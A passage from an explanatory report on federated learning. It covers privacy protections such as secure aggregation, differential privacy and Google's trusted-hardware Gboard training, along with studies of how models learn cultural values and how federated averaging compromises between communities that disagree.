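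This protects clients from a coordinator that would otherwise read their updates one by one, but not from one that invents participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator that includes one real person and simulates everyone else with zeros, so that the "sum" is that person's update. If B and C were such fakes, the coordinator would receive a total of 5, which is A's contribution.

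Secure aggregation also does not hide the sum from other clients, and the sum was all that Shrikanth and colleagues needed. In a federation of two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, so the masks do not protect them from each other. The protocol therefore suits thousands of phones much better than a handful of community organisations, unless the organisations add some other protection.

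### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the result itself can reveal. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain the idea as a promise that the outcome will be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data went in. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

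Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, a result that had a 10% chance without a woman's messages can have at most a 27% chance with them. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and it covers both the finished model and everything released during training.

Federated systems usually achieve this with clipping and noise. Clipping limits the length of each client's update u to a ceiling C by replacing u with u · min(1, C/‖u‖). If the ceiling is 2, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 2, and an update of length 1 stays the same. The system then adds random noise to the sum, with a standard deviation of z × C, where z is called the noise multiplier. Clipping ensures that no client can move the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Clipping alone does not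 give this guarantee, and it had no effect on the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. Every level of noise they tried cut exact recovery to zero.

Noise does little harm to the model when many clients take part. One of Google's keyboard models used a noise multiplier of 7.38 and 6,500 phones per round. After the system divides the sum by 6,500, the noise on each parameter is about 0.001 of the clipping limit. With 20 clients, the same protection would require noise of about 0.37 of the limit on each parameter, enough to obscure most of what the clients had learned. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. Their attack still fully succeeded against very weak noise, and noise strong enough to stop it made the model unusable. Noise and clipping can also weaken what a model learns from small groups.

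#### Whose data the guarantee covers

Every privacy guarantee applies to a particular unit of data. If the unit is a single message, someone who contributed 10,000 messages has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. User-level privacy treats everything a person contributed as one unit, and device-level privacy is equivalent for people with one device. The unit can change within a single project. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for gathering statistics on how people use AI features, and the system's guarantee covered one upload from a device. Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026 give a user-level ε of 1 for one of that system's tasks.

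Every release uses up part of a total privacy budget. Google reports privacy loss in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which expresses it as one number, ρ. A single release with noise multiplier z has ρ = 1/(2z²), and the values for independent releases add up. At z = 5, ρ is 0.02 for a phone that contributes once and 0.2 for a phone that contributes ten times. Using each phone less often therefore reduces the total privacy loss, or allows less noise for the same total.

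#### Who adds the noise

If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, nobody has to trust the coordinator, but the total noise grows with the square root of the number of clients because each adds its noise independently. With 6,500 clients, the total is about 80 times larger than if the coordinator had added noise once to the sum. A compromise is to use secure aggregation and have each client add only a small share of the noise. This needs far less noise, but fake clients can leave out their shares.

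The least demanding option, adding noise once on the server, normally requires an honest server. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) points out that many current methods assume this and give clients no way to check it. The risk is greater with the best-performing methods, which correlate the noise across rounds so that less of it builds up in the model. A dishonest server could repeat a round with different clients and use the correlation to remove noise from earlier results. The paper proposes adding the noise in trusted hardware and having randomly chosen clients audit this step.

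### Google's trusted-hardware system

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed-off server hardware that Gboard training now uses, produces a signed report to prove which code it is running. The report contains a fingerprint of the code, and the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. A phone can check this report before sending the server any data. Meta's federated system, Papaya, uses a TEE only to add up the updates that phones compute. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, Google moved the whole training process into the TEE.

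1. An engineer writes the training program. Google publishes it in a public log as part of an access policy, which also lists the fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. The phone checks that this policy and the software of a key service, itself running in TEEs, both appear in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data with a key from the key service, ties the data to the policy and uploads them once.
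4. The key service releases the decryption key only to TEEs that run the program named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model with clipping and noise, and it releases only results with differential privacy.

Google's engineers start training and receive the results, but they cannot open the uploads. The key service also prevents them from repeating a round to average away the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because that would release the round-200 model again with fresh noise. Keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, and the data then become unreadable. This time limit is weaker than the other protections. Cheu and colleagues say that outsiders could not verify its enforcement in the key service's earlier deployment.

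In the earlier system, phones computed gradients, and Google combined secure aggregation with noise added by the phones. A determined owner could inspect the software on the phone but not the code on the server. Now anyone can inspect the server program, even without taking part. However, a developer may keep secret how the program transforms each person's data before training. Auditors can confirm that the privacy guarantee still holds after this step, but they may not learn exactly what the company extracts from people's typing.

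#### Less noise for the same privacy

The program has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread their use evenly. For an English model, it had 11.8 million uploads. Training for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads per round means using an upload 32.5 million times in total, so no single upload needs to be used more than three times. The earlier system had to take phones as they became available, and it allowed each phone to contribute again after six days.

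| English model after 5,000 rounds | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any one phone could join | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of a phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The TEE system therefore needed just over half as much noise for the same guarantee. It also used a larger share of the available phones.

Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use on its keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model had a stronger privacy guarantee, with a zCDP of 0.215 against 0.641 for the old one, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. People typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often with either model.

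The standard formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) converts these figures to the more familiar ε. With δ at one in a hundred million, ε is about 7.5 for the old model and 4.2 for the new one. That is a large improvement, but 4.2 is still a weak formal guarantee, since it allows one person's data to make some result up to 67 times more likely. This is a worst case, and actual leakage is probably far smaller.

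#### What the hardware does not cover

The largest models Google has trained this way have 10 million parameters, while a small modern language model has 700 times as many. Daly and colleagues expect larger models to need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster links between machines. The test therefore shows that the design works for keyboards, but not yet that a coordinator could use it to align a chatbot.

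The hardware has known weaknesses too. An operator may be able to infer something about the data from the timing of a computation, the size of encrypted messages or the pattern of memory use. Eichner and colleagues exclude these side channels, physical tampering and processor flaws from the scope of their system design. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the hardware's manufacturer does not collude with the company running the service. Clients therefore trust a combination of companies instead of one, and a breach requires both a hardware failure and an operator willing to exploit it. This protects clients better than trusting the operator alone, though some may not want to rely on either company. Google has begun to combine protections in an analytics system, announced in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), that uses both a new secure aggregation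 protocol and TEEs.

#### When the data do leave the device

Papaya and the cancer centres' federation still keep raw data on the client, but Google's newer system does not. Even so, the newer system may well protect people better than Google's older one, because outsiders can check the server's code. The location of the data is therefore a poor measure of privacy.

Where data is held can still matter for other reasons. A community may have a rule that recordings of its elders must stay on its own machines. Uploading them in encrypted form would break that rule even if no person heard them. The community needs to ask any coordinator exactly what the client sends, which programs can decrypt it and for how long, and what those programs may release.

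### Whether an update counts as personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data, so a federation's legal duties depend partly on whether its updates count as personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy authority, addressed this question with Spain's data protection agency in June 2025. According to the EDPS's *Federated Learning* (2025), the organisation responsible for the data must judge each system separately, by asking whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange. It must do this when it designs the system and make the same assessment of the finished model.

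The EDPS considers federated learning less risky than sharing full datasets and thinks that reconstructing the data will be impossible in most cases. It also warns against treating updates as anonymous, and the attacks published in 2026 strengthen that warning, at least for small federations that fine-tune language models without noise. The attacks are less relevant to large, noisy averages. In Google's newer system, phones do send training data, so the usual data minimisation argument, which the EDPS also makes, does not apply. The argument for that system has to rely on encryption and limits on how the data is used.

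The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) also warns that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output, and suggests combining it with differential privacy.

A Swedish case shows how much can depend on such assessments. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority found that the local models might contain sensitive information, and that one provider could perhaps reconstruct it from the other's model. The project did not continue. Valadi and colleagues regret this and note that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning. But the concern was reasonable, because with only two participants, secure aggregation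 cannot hide either one's update from the other.

### One person's record and a community's knowledge

All these protections concern the privacy of individuals. Communities may also want to protect things that no single member owns, such as the location of a sacred site, the recipe for a remedy or a way of speaking reserved for certain ceremonies. Differential privacy is not designed for this. Ponomareva and colleagues describe its purpose, for artificial datasets, as preserving the overall trends in the data while protecting the individuals who contributed, and knowledge that many members share is one of those trends.

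When 50 people in a valley mention the same burial ground in their messages, a model trained with user-level privacy at ε = 1 must behave almost the same if any one of them withdraws. The guarantee for all 50 together is only 50ε, which allows some results to become e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times more likely and so sets no limit in practice. The model may therefore learn the place's name and what people do there without exposing any one person's messages. Secure aggregation and TEEs would not prevent this, because they only hide contributions on their way to the model and don't remove what those contributions share.

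This is also why federated learning can be useful to communities. A group that wants a keyboard to support its vocabulary relies on the model learning what its members have in common. Making the whole community the unit of privacy would protect that shared knowledge, but the model would then come out almost the same whether or not the community took part, so the community would lose most of its influence over it.

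A community that wants to share its everyday words but not its ceremonial ones therefore has to decide what goes into training. Google's access policies could in principle enforce part of that decision, since they fix in advance which programs may read the data. But Google writes those policies, and phone owners can only accept them or opt out individually. If one of the 50 opts out because the burial ground is not hers alone to disclose, the model can still learn about it from the other 49.

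## What local data can teach a model about contexts and values

The simplest local context a phone can supply is a word its keyboard lacks. Gboard's language models use a fixed vocabulary. Sun and Sun explain in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (2024) that the missing words include new ones such as "Wordle" and deliberate misspellings such as "cooool". The gaps are larger in languages whose vocabulary Google is still building.

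### Counting the words a keyboard lacks

Google first looked for words missing from Gboard's vocabulary by having phones vote on them one letter at a time. Once enough phones have voted for "CO", a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" votes for "COV" and reveals nothing about the rest of the word. Each phone adds noise to its vote, and the server drops any beginning that gets too few votes. The words found this way accounted for 16.8% of the missing words in English and 17.5% in Indonesian. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong privacy guarantee, an ε of 0.315, for the released US English words.

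The method collects votes from about 500,000 people for each letter position, and each person votes on only one position. Words can have up to 15 characters, so a full search can involve 7.5 million people. A language with 200,000 speakers would not have enough voters for even the first letter.

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a replacement for an older method of finding new words. A program inside a TEE counts the words, limits how many unknown words each phone may contribute, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words whose noisy count passes a threshold. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the older one took weeks and often failed to find new words in languages with few users. People type in more than 900 languages on Gboard, and the new method should reach more of them.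 However, the paper gives a count only for Indonesian, which has millions of Gboard users. The threshold also excludes words that only a small community uses.

Google calls this work federated analytics. It produces a list of words with approximate frequencies but does not directly train a model. Engineers have to add the words to the vocabulary and retrain the language model before the keyboard can predict when someone will want them.

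Such a word list can also come from people who know the language. Google worked with the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, to add place names, technical words such as "tensiómetro" (a blood pressure monitor) and verb forms particular to Spain, such as "cuidáis". After Google retrained the Spanish model, the share of words outside the vocabulary fell by 7.3%. For a language with few phone users, working with a dictionary-maker may be a better way to find words than counting them privately on phones.

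### What hospitals gain from one another

Hospital federations train shared models on local records, and researchers can compare these with models that each hospital trains alone. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) did this in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, using data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Compared with training at each hospital alone, federated averaging raised the mean AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. Another method, which combined decision trees from all the hospitals instead of averaging parameters, raised it by 0.053.

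The averages hide large differences between hospitals. The smallest one, with 86 patients, gained 0.351 from the shared neural network. That figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.62) because the researchers kept only a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing, about 17 people here. Another hospital, in Luziânia, lost 0.088. At the two largest hospitals, the neural network trained on local data alone was slightly better than the shared one. For most hospitals, the confidence interval included zero.

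Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, simulated a federation of six HIV clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico, with 22,234 patients. For predicting tuberculosis, models trained at single sites averaged an AUC of 0.831, the best federated method 0.844 and the best pooled one 0.848. The Haitian site held about 60% of the patients and gained almost nothing. It also has a much higher prevalence of HIV and fewer resources for treatment than the other sites.

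To separate the effect of a site's size from the effect of other differences between sites, Jackson and colleagues reshuffled the patients so that the sites differed only in size. Smaller sites still tended to gain more. But in the real data, the two Honduran clinics, with 382 and 283 patients, had gained very different amounts, which size alone could not explain.

Other studies broadly support this pattern. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery at 23 American hospitals. The AUC was 0.770 for single-hospital models, 0.826 for a method that combined the predictions of all the hospitals' models, and 0.856 for pooled training. A hospital's own model beat the combined one at only one to five hospitals, depending on the severity of the injury. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure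 for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres improved, and those with the weakest models of their own improved most. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since each centre's gain is calculated by subtracting its starting score. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) is less encouraging, since its federated models did not consistently beat local ones. The benefit was clearest where local data were scarce.

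The smallest Brazilian hospital gained from the shared model because its patients resembled patients elsewhere closely enough for other hospitals' data to help. It supplied only 0.5% of the patients, so it can have had very little influence on the model. Gains like this therefore don't show that a shared model learns each hospital's local context. Jackson and colleagues found better evidence of local context when they then gave each clinic a copy of the shared model and trained it further on that clinic's own records. The retrained copies usually matched or improved on the shared version, so some useful patterns were specific to a site, and averaging had weakened them.

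### From what people do to what they think right

Typing logs and medical records are weak evidence of values. A log includes messages people regret and phrases they use only because an employer expects them. Suppose records from the Kenyan hospital imagined earlier show that relatives attend most conversations about a grave diagnosis. The clinicians may believe families belong there, or the patients may be too ill to travel alone. A model trained on the records could learn to predict that relatives will attend without learning whether anyone thinks they should.

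Survey data need the same care. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built training data from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about what people ought to do. The other 18 were about how respondents see the world, such as whether elections are fair, or what they do themselves, such as how often they attend religious services. The researchers dropped these because knowing how often someone worships does not tell a model what to advise.

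To learn values, a model needs answers to questions like these, or preference data. Three recent studies show what models can learn from such data when trained centrally. Since federated averaging usually does no better than pooled training on the same data, their results put a rough upper bound on what a federation could achieve with similar data and methods. The studies did not test federation itself, so they don't show how much extra data it would attract or how much would be lost in merging the local models.

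### Training a model on one country's answers

PLURAL covers 20 countries, with 100 survey respondents from each, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models turned each respondent's survey answers into realistic dilemmas with two replies, one consistent with the person's answers and one not, producing about 500,000 comparisons in total. For example, if someone had ranked family well above work, the dilemma might be about a promotion in a distant city. Agarwal and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

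They tested these models against a different survey, GLOBE, which scored 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7. The researchers then measured how far the average on each dimension was from the country's GLOBE score. Training reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could have been chance.

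The survey answers themselves seem to have mattered. In a separate test for India, the researchers produced the same number of comparisons from invented personas instead of real respondents. These comparisons reduced the error by 7.0%, while the survey-based ones reduced it by 18.1%.

People in some countries noticed the difference too. In a blind test, evaluators in India had a 72% probability of choosing the trained model's reply over the original's, and those in Japan had a 71% probability. In Brazil it was 58%, not reliably better than chance. The effect would probably be weaker in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. They asked which reply was more typical of values commonly held in the country, so an evaluator could choose a reply and still think it bad advice.

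The trained models also differed from each other much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the preferred replies without seeing the rejected ones, kept 30%. Scores for gender equality barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a conflict with the model's earlier safety training, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. A federation would face the same problem, because its clients may sincerely hold views that the coordinator has trained the model to reject.

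### When every option expresses the same values

Preference data can also be flawed before anyone trains a model on them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies differed along a known dimension of values, and the fourth was a language model's default reply.

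The analysis used two dimensions, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security (which survey researchers call survival values) to concern with personal autonomy. People within every country differed widely on both. The team gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy, a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

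This narrowness matters because language models usually generate the replies that people are asked to compare. If a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith. When all four options are secular, their choice can show which secular reply they like best, but not whether they wanted a religious one. Sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included a traditional reply only 15% of the time, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

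The team tested whether models could learn these values anyway. Training on ordinary sampled replies barely changed the models, even when the replies came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values. Models trained on those replies beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The models had already been able to express the missing values, but did not do so by default. Another language model chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the test shows that the values became learnable but does not show whether people liked the trained models.

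A federation that asks its clients to rate replies from one shared model would have the same problem, however many communities took part. A hospital in Nairobi could keep every rating on its own server, and its clinicians could still never see the reply they would have preferred. Asking the model for varied replies is a cheap remedy, but collecting the ratings costs more. The team paid 3,603 people between $28 and $90 an hour to make the 233,319 comparisons in its published dataset.

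### Better average scores, fewer different answers

A model can match a population better on average while losing most of the variety in its answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer 31 questions as particular respondents, described by details such as country, age, sex and education.

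For a question with m ordered options, the similarity of answers y₁ and y₂ is 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (m − 1), so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of two-thirds. For questions with unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it is imitating. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100, and real people's answers had a diversity of 37.9.

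Fine-tuning raised alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. It also had the following effects.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question before | Options used per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
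| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer to nearly every question, whoever they were imitating.

A model can get a higher average score by always giving the majority's answer than by reproducing the population's split. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose answer A and 40 choose B, and the model has no information about who chose which. If it always answers A, it is right 60 times. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it reflects the split but is right only about 52 times (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40).

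Zhang and colleagues also found that models settled on answers most people had not chosen. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". The researchers interpret this as defaulting to a safe middle option. That cannot be the whole explanation, because "somewhat" would have scored higher on their own measure, at about 0.80 against 0.74 for "not very much", given the shares they report. Alignment also fell for some people, including one Nigerian persona, for whom it dropped from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen models.

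Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data did not prevent the loss of diversity, so an excess of Western answers was probably not the cause. The study has its own weakness as a test of values, because its main example asks how often people attend religious services, a type of question that Agarwal and colleagues excluded. It also tested only supervised fine-tuning, but PLURAL's results suggest that preference training can reduce diversity even more. PLURAL also trained a separate model for each country, and the models still ended up similar, so giving each community its own adapter may not be enough to preserve the differences between communities.

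### The model they all start from

Some of this sameness is present before any local training. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten models to answer a values questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers differed little between countries and lay near the middle of most scales. Because such answers would fit an average country by default, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country, so that a higher ratio means a better fit. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, and Bangladesh scored lowest at 0.59. The five models from Chinese developers also fitted the United States better than China.

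Those models are now old, but the more recent studies found related problems. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that regional models fluent in a local language can still reflect American values.

### A country is not one culture

Most of these experiments use the country as the unit of culture, largely because surveys do. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to examine how well this works. On a standard values questionnaire, the average gap was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures, so a national average hides differences almost as large as those it is meant to capture.

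Ratings of AI replies vary within countries too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservative participants rated the replies' emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberal participants did. Training on data that kept such disagreements reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

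Even a small client, such as a village or a hospital, contains disagreement, and its members may describe their community's values differently from their own. Yao and colleagues asked people for both their own values and those they thought their community held, and the two sets of answers differed. Answers about the community tend to favour well-known norms and may lag behind changes in what people believe. A local organisation that collects judgements needs to decide which of the two it wants and tell its raters.

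### What a question can capture

Answers to general questionnaires also poorly predict particular decisions. Yao and colleagues tested whether people's answers to an abstract values survey predicted which values they would put first in concrete situations. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. People gave more weight to conformity than to making their own choices on law and social justice, but the order reversed on personal life decisions. This weakens the case for training on survey answers alone. That includes PLURAL's survey answers, because its respondents never saw the dilemmas that language models wrote for them.

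Preference data have the opposite problem. They concern particular replies, but people choose between replies for many reasons. Yao and colleagues examined the explanations users gave in an earlier dataset, looking only at conversations about values or controversial subjects. Of the explanations, 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even when two replies expressed very different values, users did not become steadily more likely to cite values as their reason. A model trained on millions of such choices from across a federation might learn mostly that people everywhere like clear and useful answers.

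When Yao and colleagues let participants pick the situations that best revealed their culture's values, Singaporeans chose religion and politics more often than the average across the four groups, and Chinese participants chose family more often. A coordinator who sends every client the same list of prompts would miss these differences.

A more direct approach is to ask people for their reasons. One participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared most about accuracy and the second about public order. Recording only their answers would miss this difference, so Yao and colleagues had participants rank the values behind each answer before writing it. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with their rankings, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the order carried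 some information. Rankings were also more alike within one culture and subject than across subjects, which suggests that a community could reuse them for related questions but that they might not apply to unrelated ones.

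## What averaging does when local datasets disagree

Federated averaging merges clients' models the same way whether or not their datasets agree. One shared model can in principle learn from all the datasets if they only cover different cases, but it has to compromise if they give different answers to the same question. Where the compromise falls depends on how much data each client holds and how long each client trains between rounds.

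### Kinds of heterogeneity

Heterogeneity means any difference between clients' datasets. Engineers also call heterogeneous data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classifies these differences in terms of an input x, such as a photograph or a prompt, and its label y, such as the name of an object or a judgement about a reply.

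| What differs between clients | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(x) | People write the same word with a different slant |
| Label frequencies | P(y) | Kangaroos live only in Australia and in zoos |
| What a label looks like | P(x given y) | Houses look different around the world |
| Amount of data | n_k | One phone holds far more messages than another |
| Labels for the same input | P(y given x) | Two people judge the mood of the same sentence differently |

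The last row is concept shift. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) also uses that term for the third row, but only the last row involves disagreement. An Australian client and a Norwegian one may hold very different photographs but agree on the name of every animal in them. A model trained on both sets could be right for both clients, and more data would help it. Unequal amounts of data also matter little by themselves. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which they did not hurt accuracy. But when clients disagree, unequal amounts matter a great deal because they determine whose answers count most.

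The boundary is less clear in practice. Label frequencies can change the best guess about an ambiguous input. A fever is more likely to be malaria where malaria is common, for example, though clinics in different regions would still accept the same blood test. Concept shift does not always come from values. Two hospitals may prefer different replies about a drug because only one of them stocks it, and their ratings would look just like a moral disagreement. Adding the missing fact to the prompt would resolve the difference over the drug, but not a disagreement about whether relatives should hear a diagnosis before the patient does.

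### Two communities and one question

Suppose a federation asks people whether a doctor should have the family present when giving a patient a grave diagnosis. In community A, 90% say yes, compared with 20% in community B. Community A supplies 80% of the answers. The shared model has no information about which community a user comes from, so it gives a single probability of yes, q, for everyone.

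The model's loss on each answer is −ln of the probability it gave to that answer. Of all the answers, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 are yes, so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.76 ln q − 0.24 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.76. A developer who pooled the data would get the same value.

To see what this costs each community, compare the shared model with one fitted to that community alone. If a share p of the community says yes, the excess loss is

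p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The excess is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. At q = 0.76, it is about 0.06 nats for A and 0.70 for B. On a geometric average, the shared model therefore gives A's answers 94% of the probability that a model fitted to A would give them, but gives B's answers only 50% of the probability that a model fitted to B would.

Collecting ten times as many answers from each community, training longer or using a larger model would leave the optimum at 0.76. The average excess loss, 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.19 nats, is the lowest that any model can reach if it makes the same prediction for both communities. It equals the information that a person's community carries about their answer, which is missing from the model's input. A model given each person's community could predict 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, with no excess loss.

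Changing the weights shifts the compromise but doesn't remove it. With equal weights, the optimum is 0.55 and the excess loss is much more even, at 0.29 nats for A and 0.26 for B. But chatbots and keyboards often give only their most likely answer, in which case a model at 0.55 outputs "yes" every time, just as it would at 0.76. The output would change to "no" only if B had more than 57% of the weight, and A would then get "no" every time.

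*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026) created an extreme version of this conflict with images. Groups of clients used the same ten labels but attached them to different classes of image, so images that one group labeled "3" might be labeled "7" by another. The figures below show accuracy measured against each client's own labels.

| Training method | Digits, 2 groups | Digits, 5 groups | Photographs, 2 groups | Photographs, 5 groups |
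|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 49.5% | 30.6% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| Each client alone | 98.1% | 96.9% | 66.8% | 55.8% |
| One model with a summary of the client's data | 99.2% | 98.9% | 80.8% | 78.8% |

With two groups, federated averaging scored about as well as a model that works for one group and fails for the other. Clients did far better training on their own. The best results came from a single shared model that also received 32 numbers summarising the client's images and labels, so sharing a model was not itself the problem. Brännvall trained that model on pooled data, not in federated rounds. Its results come from single runs, but the gap is much too large for chance to explain. Randomly shuffled labels are a harsher conflict than most disagreements between people.

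The summary has to include labels. Fenoglio and colleagues' system groups clients with similar data and trains a model for each group. It can assign a new client with no labelled data to a group, but only by comparing inputs. If people in A and B ask the same questions in the same words, this comparison can't show which group a new client belongs to. A community therefore has to supply some of its own judgements before any such system can detect its disagreement.

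### How local training moves the compromise

In the example, we assumed that training reaches the pooled optimum. With many local steps per round, client drift usually leads federated averaging to a different solution.

Suppose the model stores its answer as a single parameter, the log-odds z = ln(q/(1 − q)). Neural networks commonly do this because log-odds can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The gradient of a client's loss is then q − p. At q = 0.76, the gradient is −0.14 for A and +0.56 for B. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 turn these into −0.112 and +0.112, which cancel, so the shared model stays at 0.76 if clients take one step per round.

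After a second local step, the weighted gradients no longer cancel, because each client now starts from its own model. With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes A's model to 0.785 and B's to 0.644. Their new gradients are −0.115 and +0.444, or −0.092 and +0.089 after weighting. B's weighted gradient has shrunk more than A's, so the average moves slightly towards A.

If both clients train until their models stop changing, A's log-odds reach ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and B's reach ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The coordinator's average is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 1.48, or a probability of 0.81. The table gives the value at which the shared model settles after many rounds.

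| Local training per round | Shared model's probability of yes | Excess loss for A | Excess loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Ten steps, learning rate 1 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Until each client's model stops changing | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

A coordinator who lengthens local training to save bandwidth might unintentionally make the model worse for B. The shift favours whichever group is closer to unanimous, even if it is the smaller one, because log-odds grow without limit as the share saying yes approaches 0% or 100%. If only 1% of B said yes, the pooled optimum would be 0.72, but averaging fully trained models would give 0.70, which is closer to B's view.

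In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain that each client's model moves toward that client's own optimum, so the averaged model moves toward the average of those optima, which may not minimize the average loss. They prove that this can slow federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step, so dropouts and random sampling are not the underlying cause.

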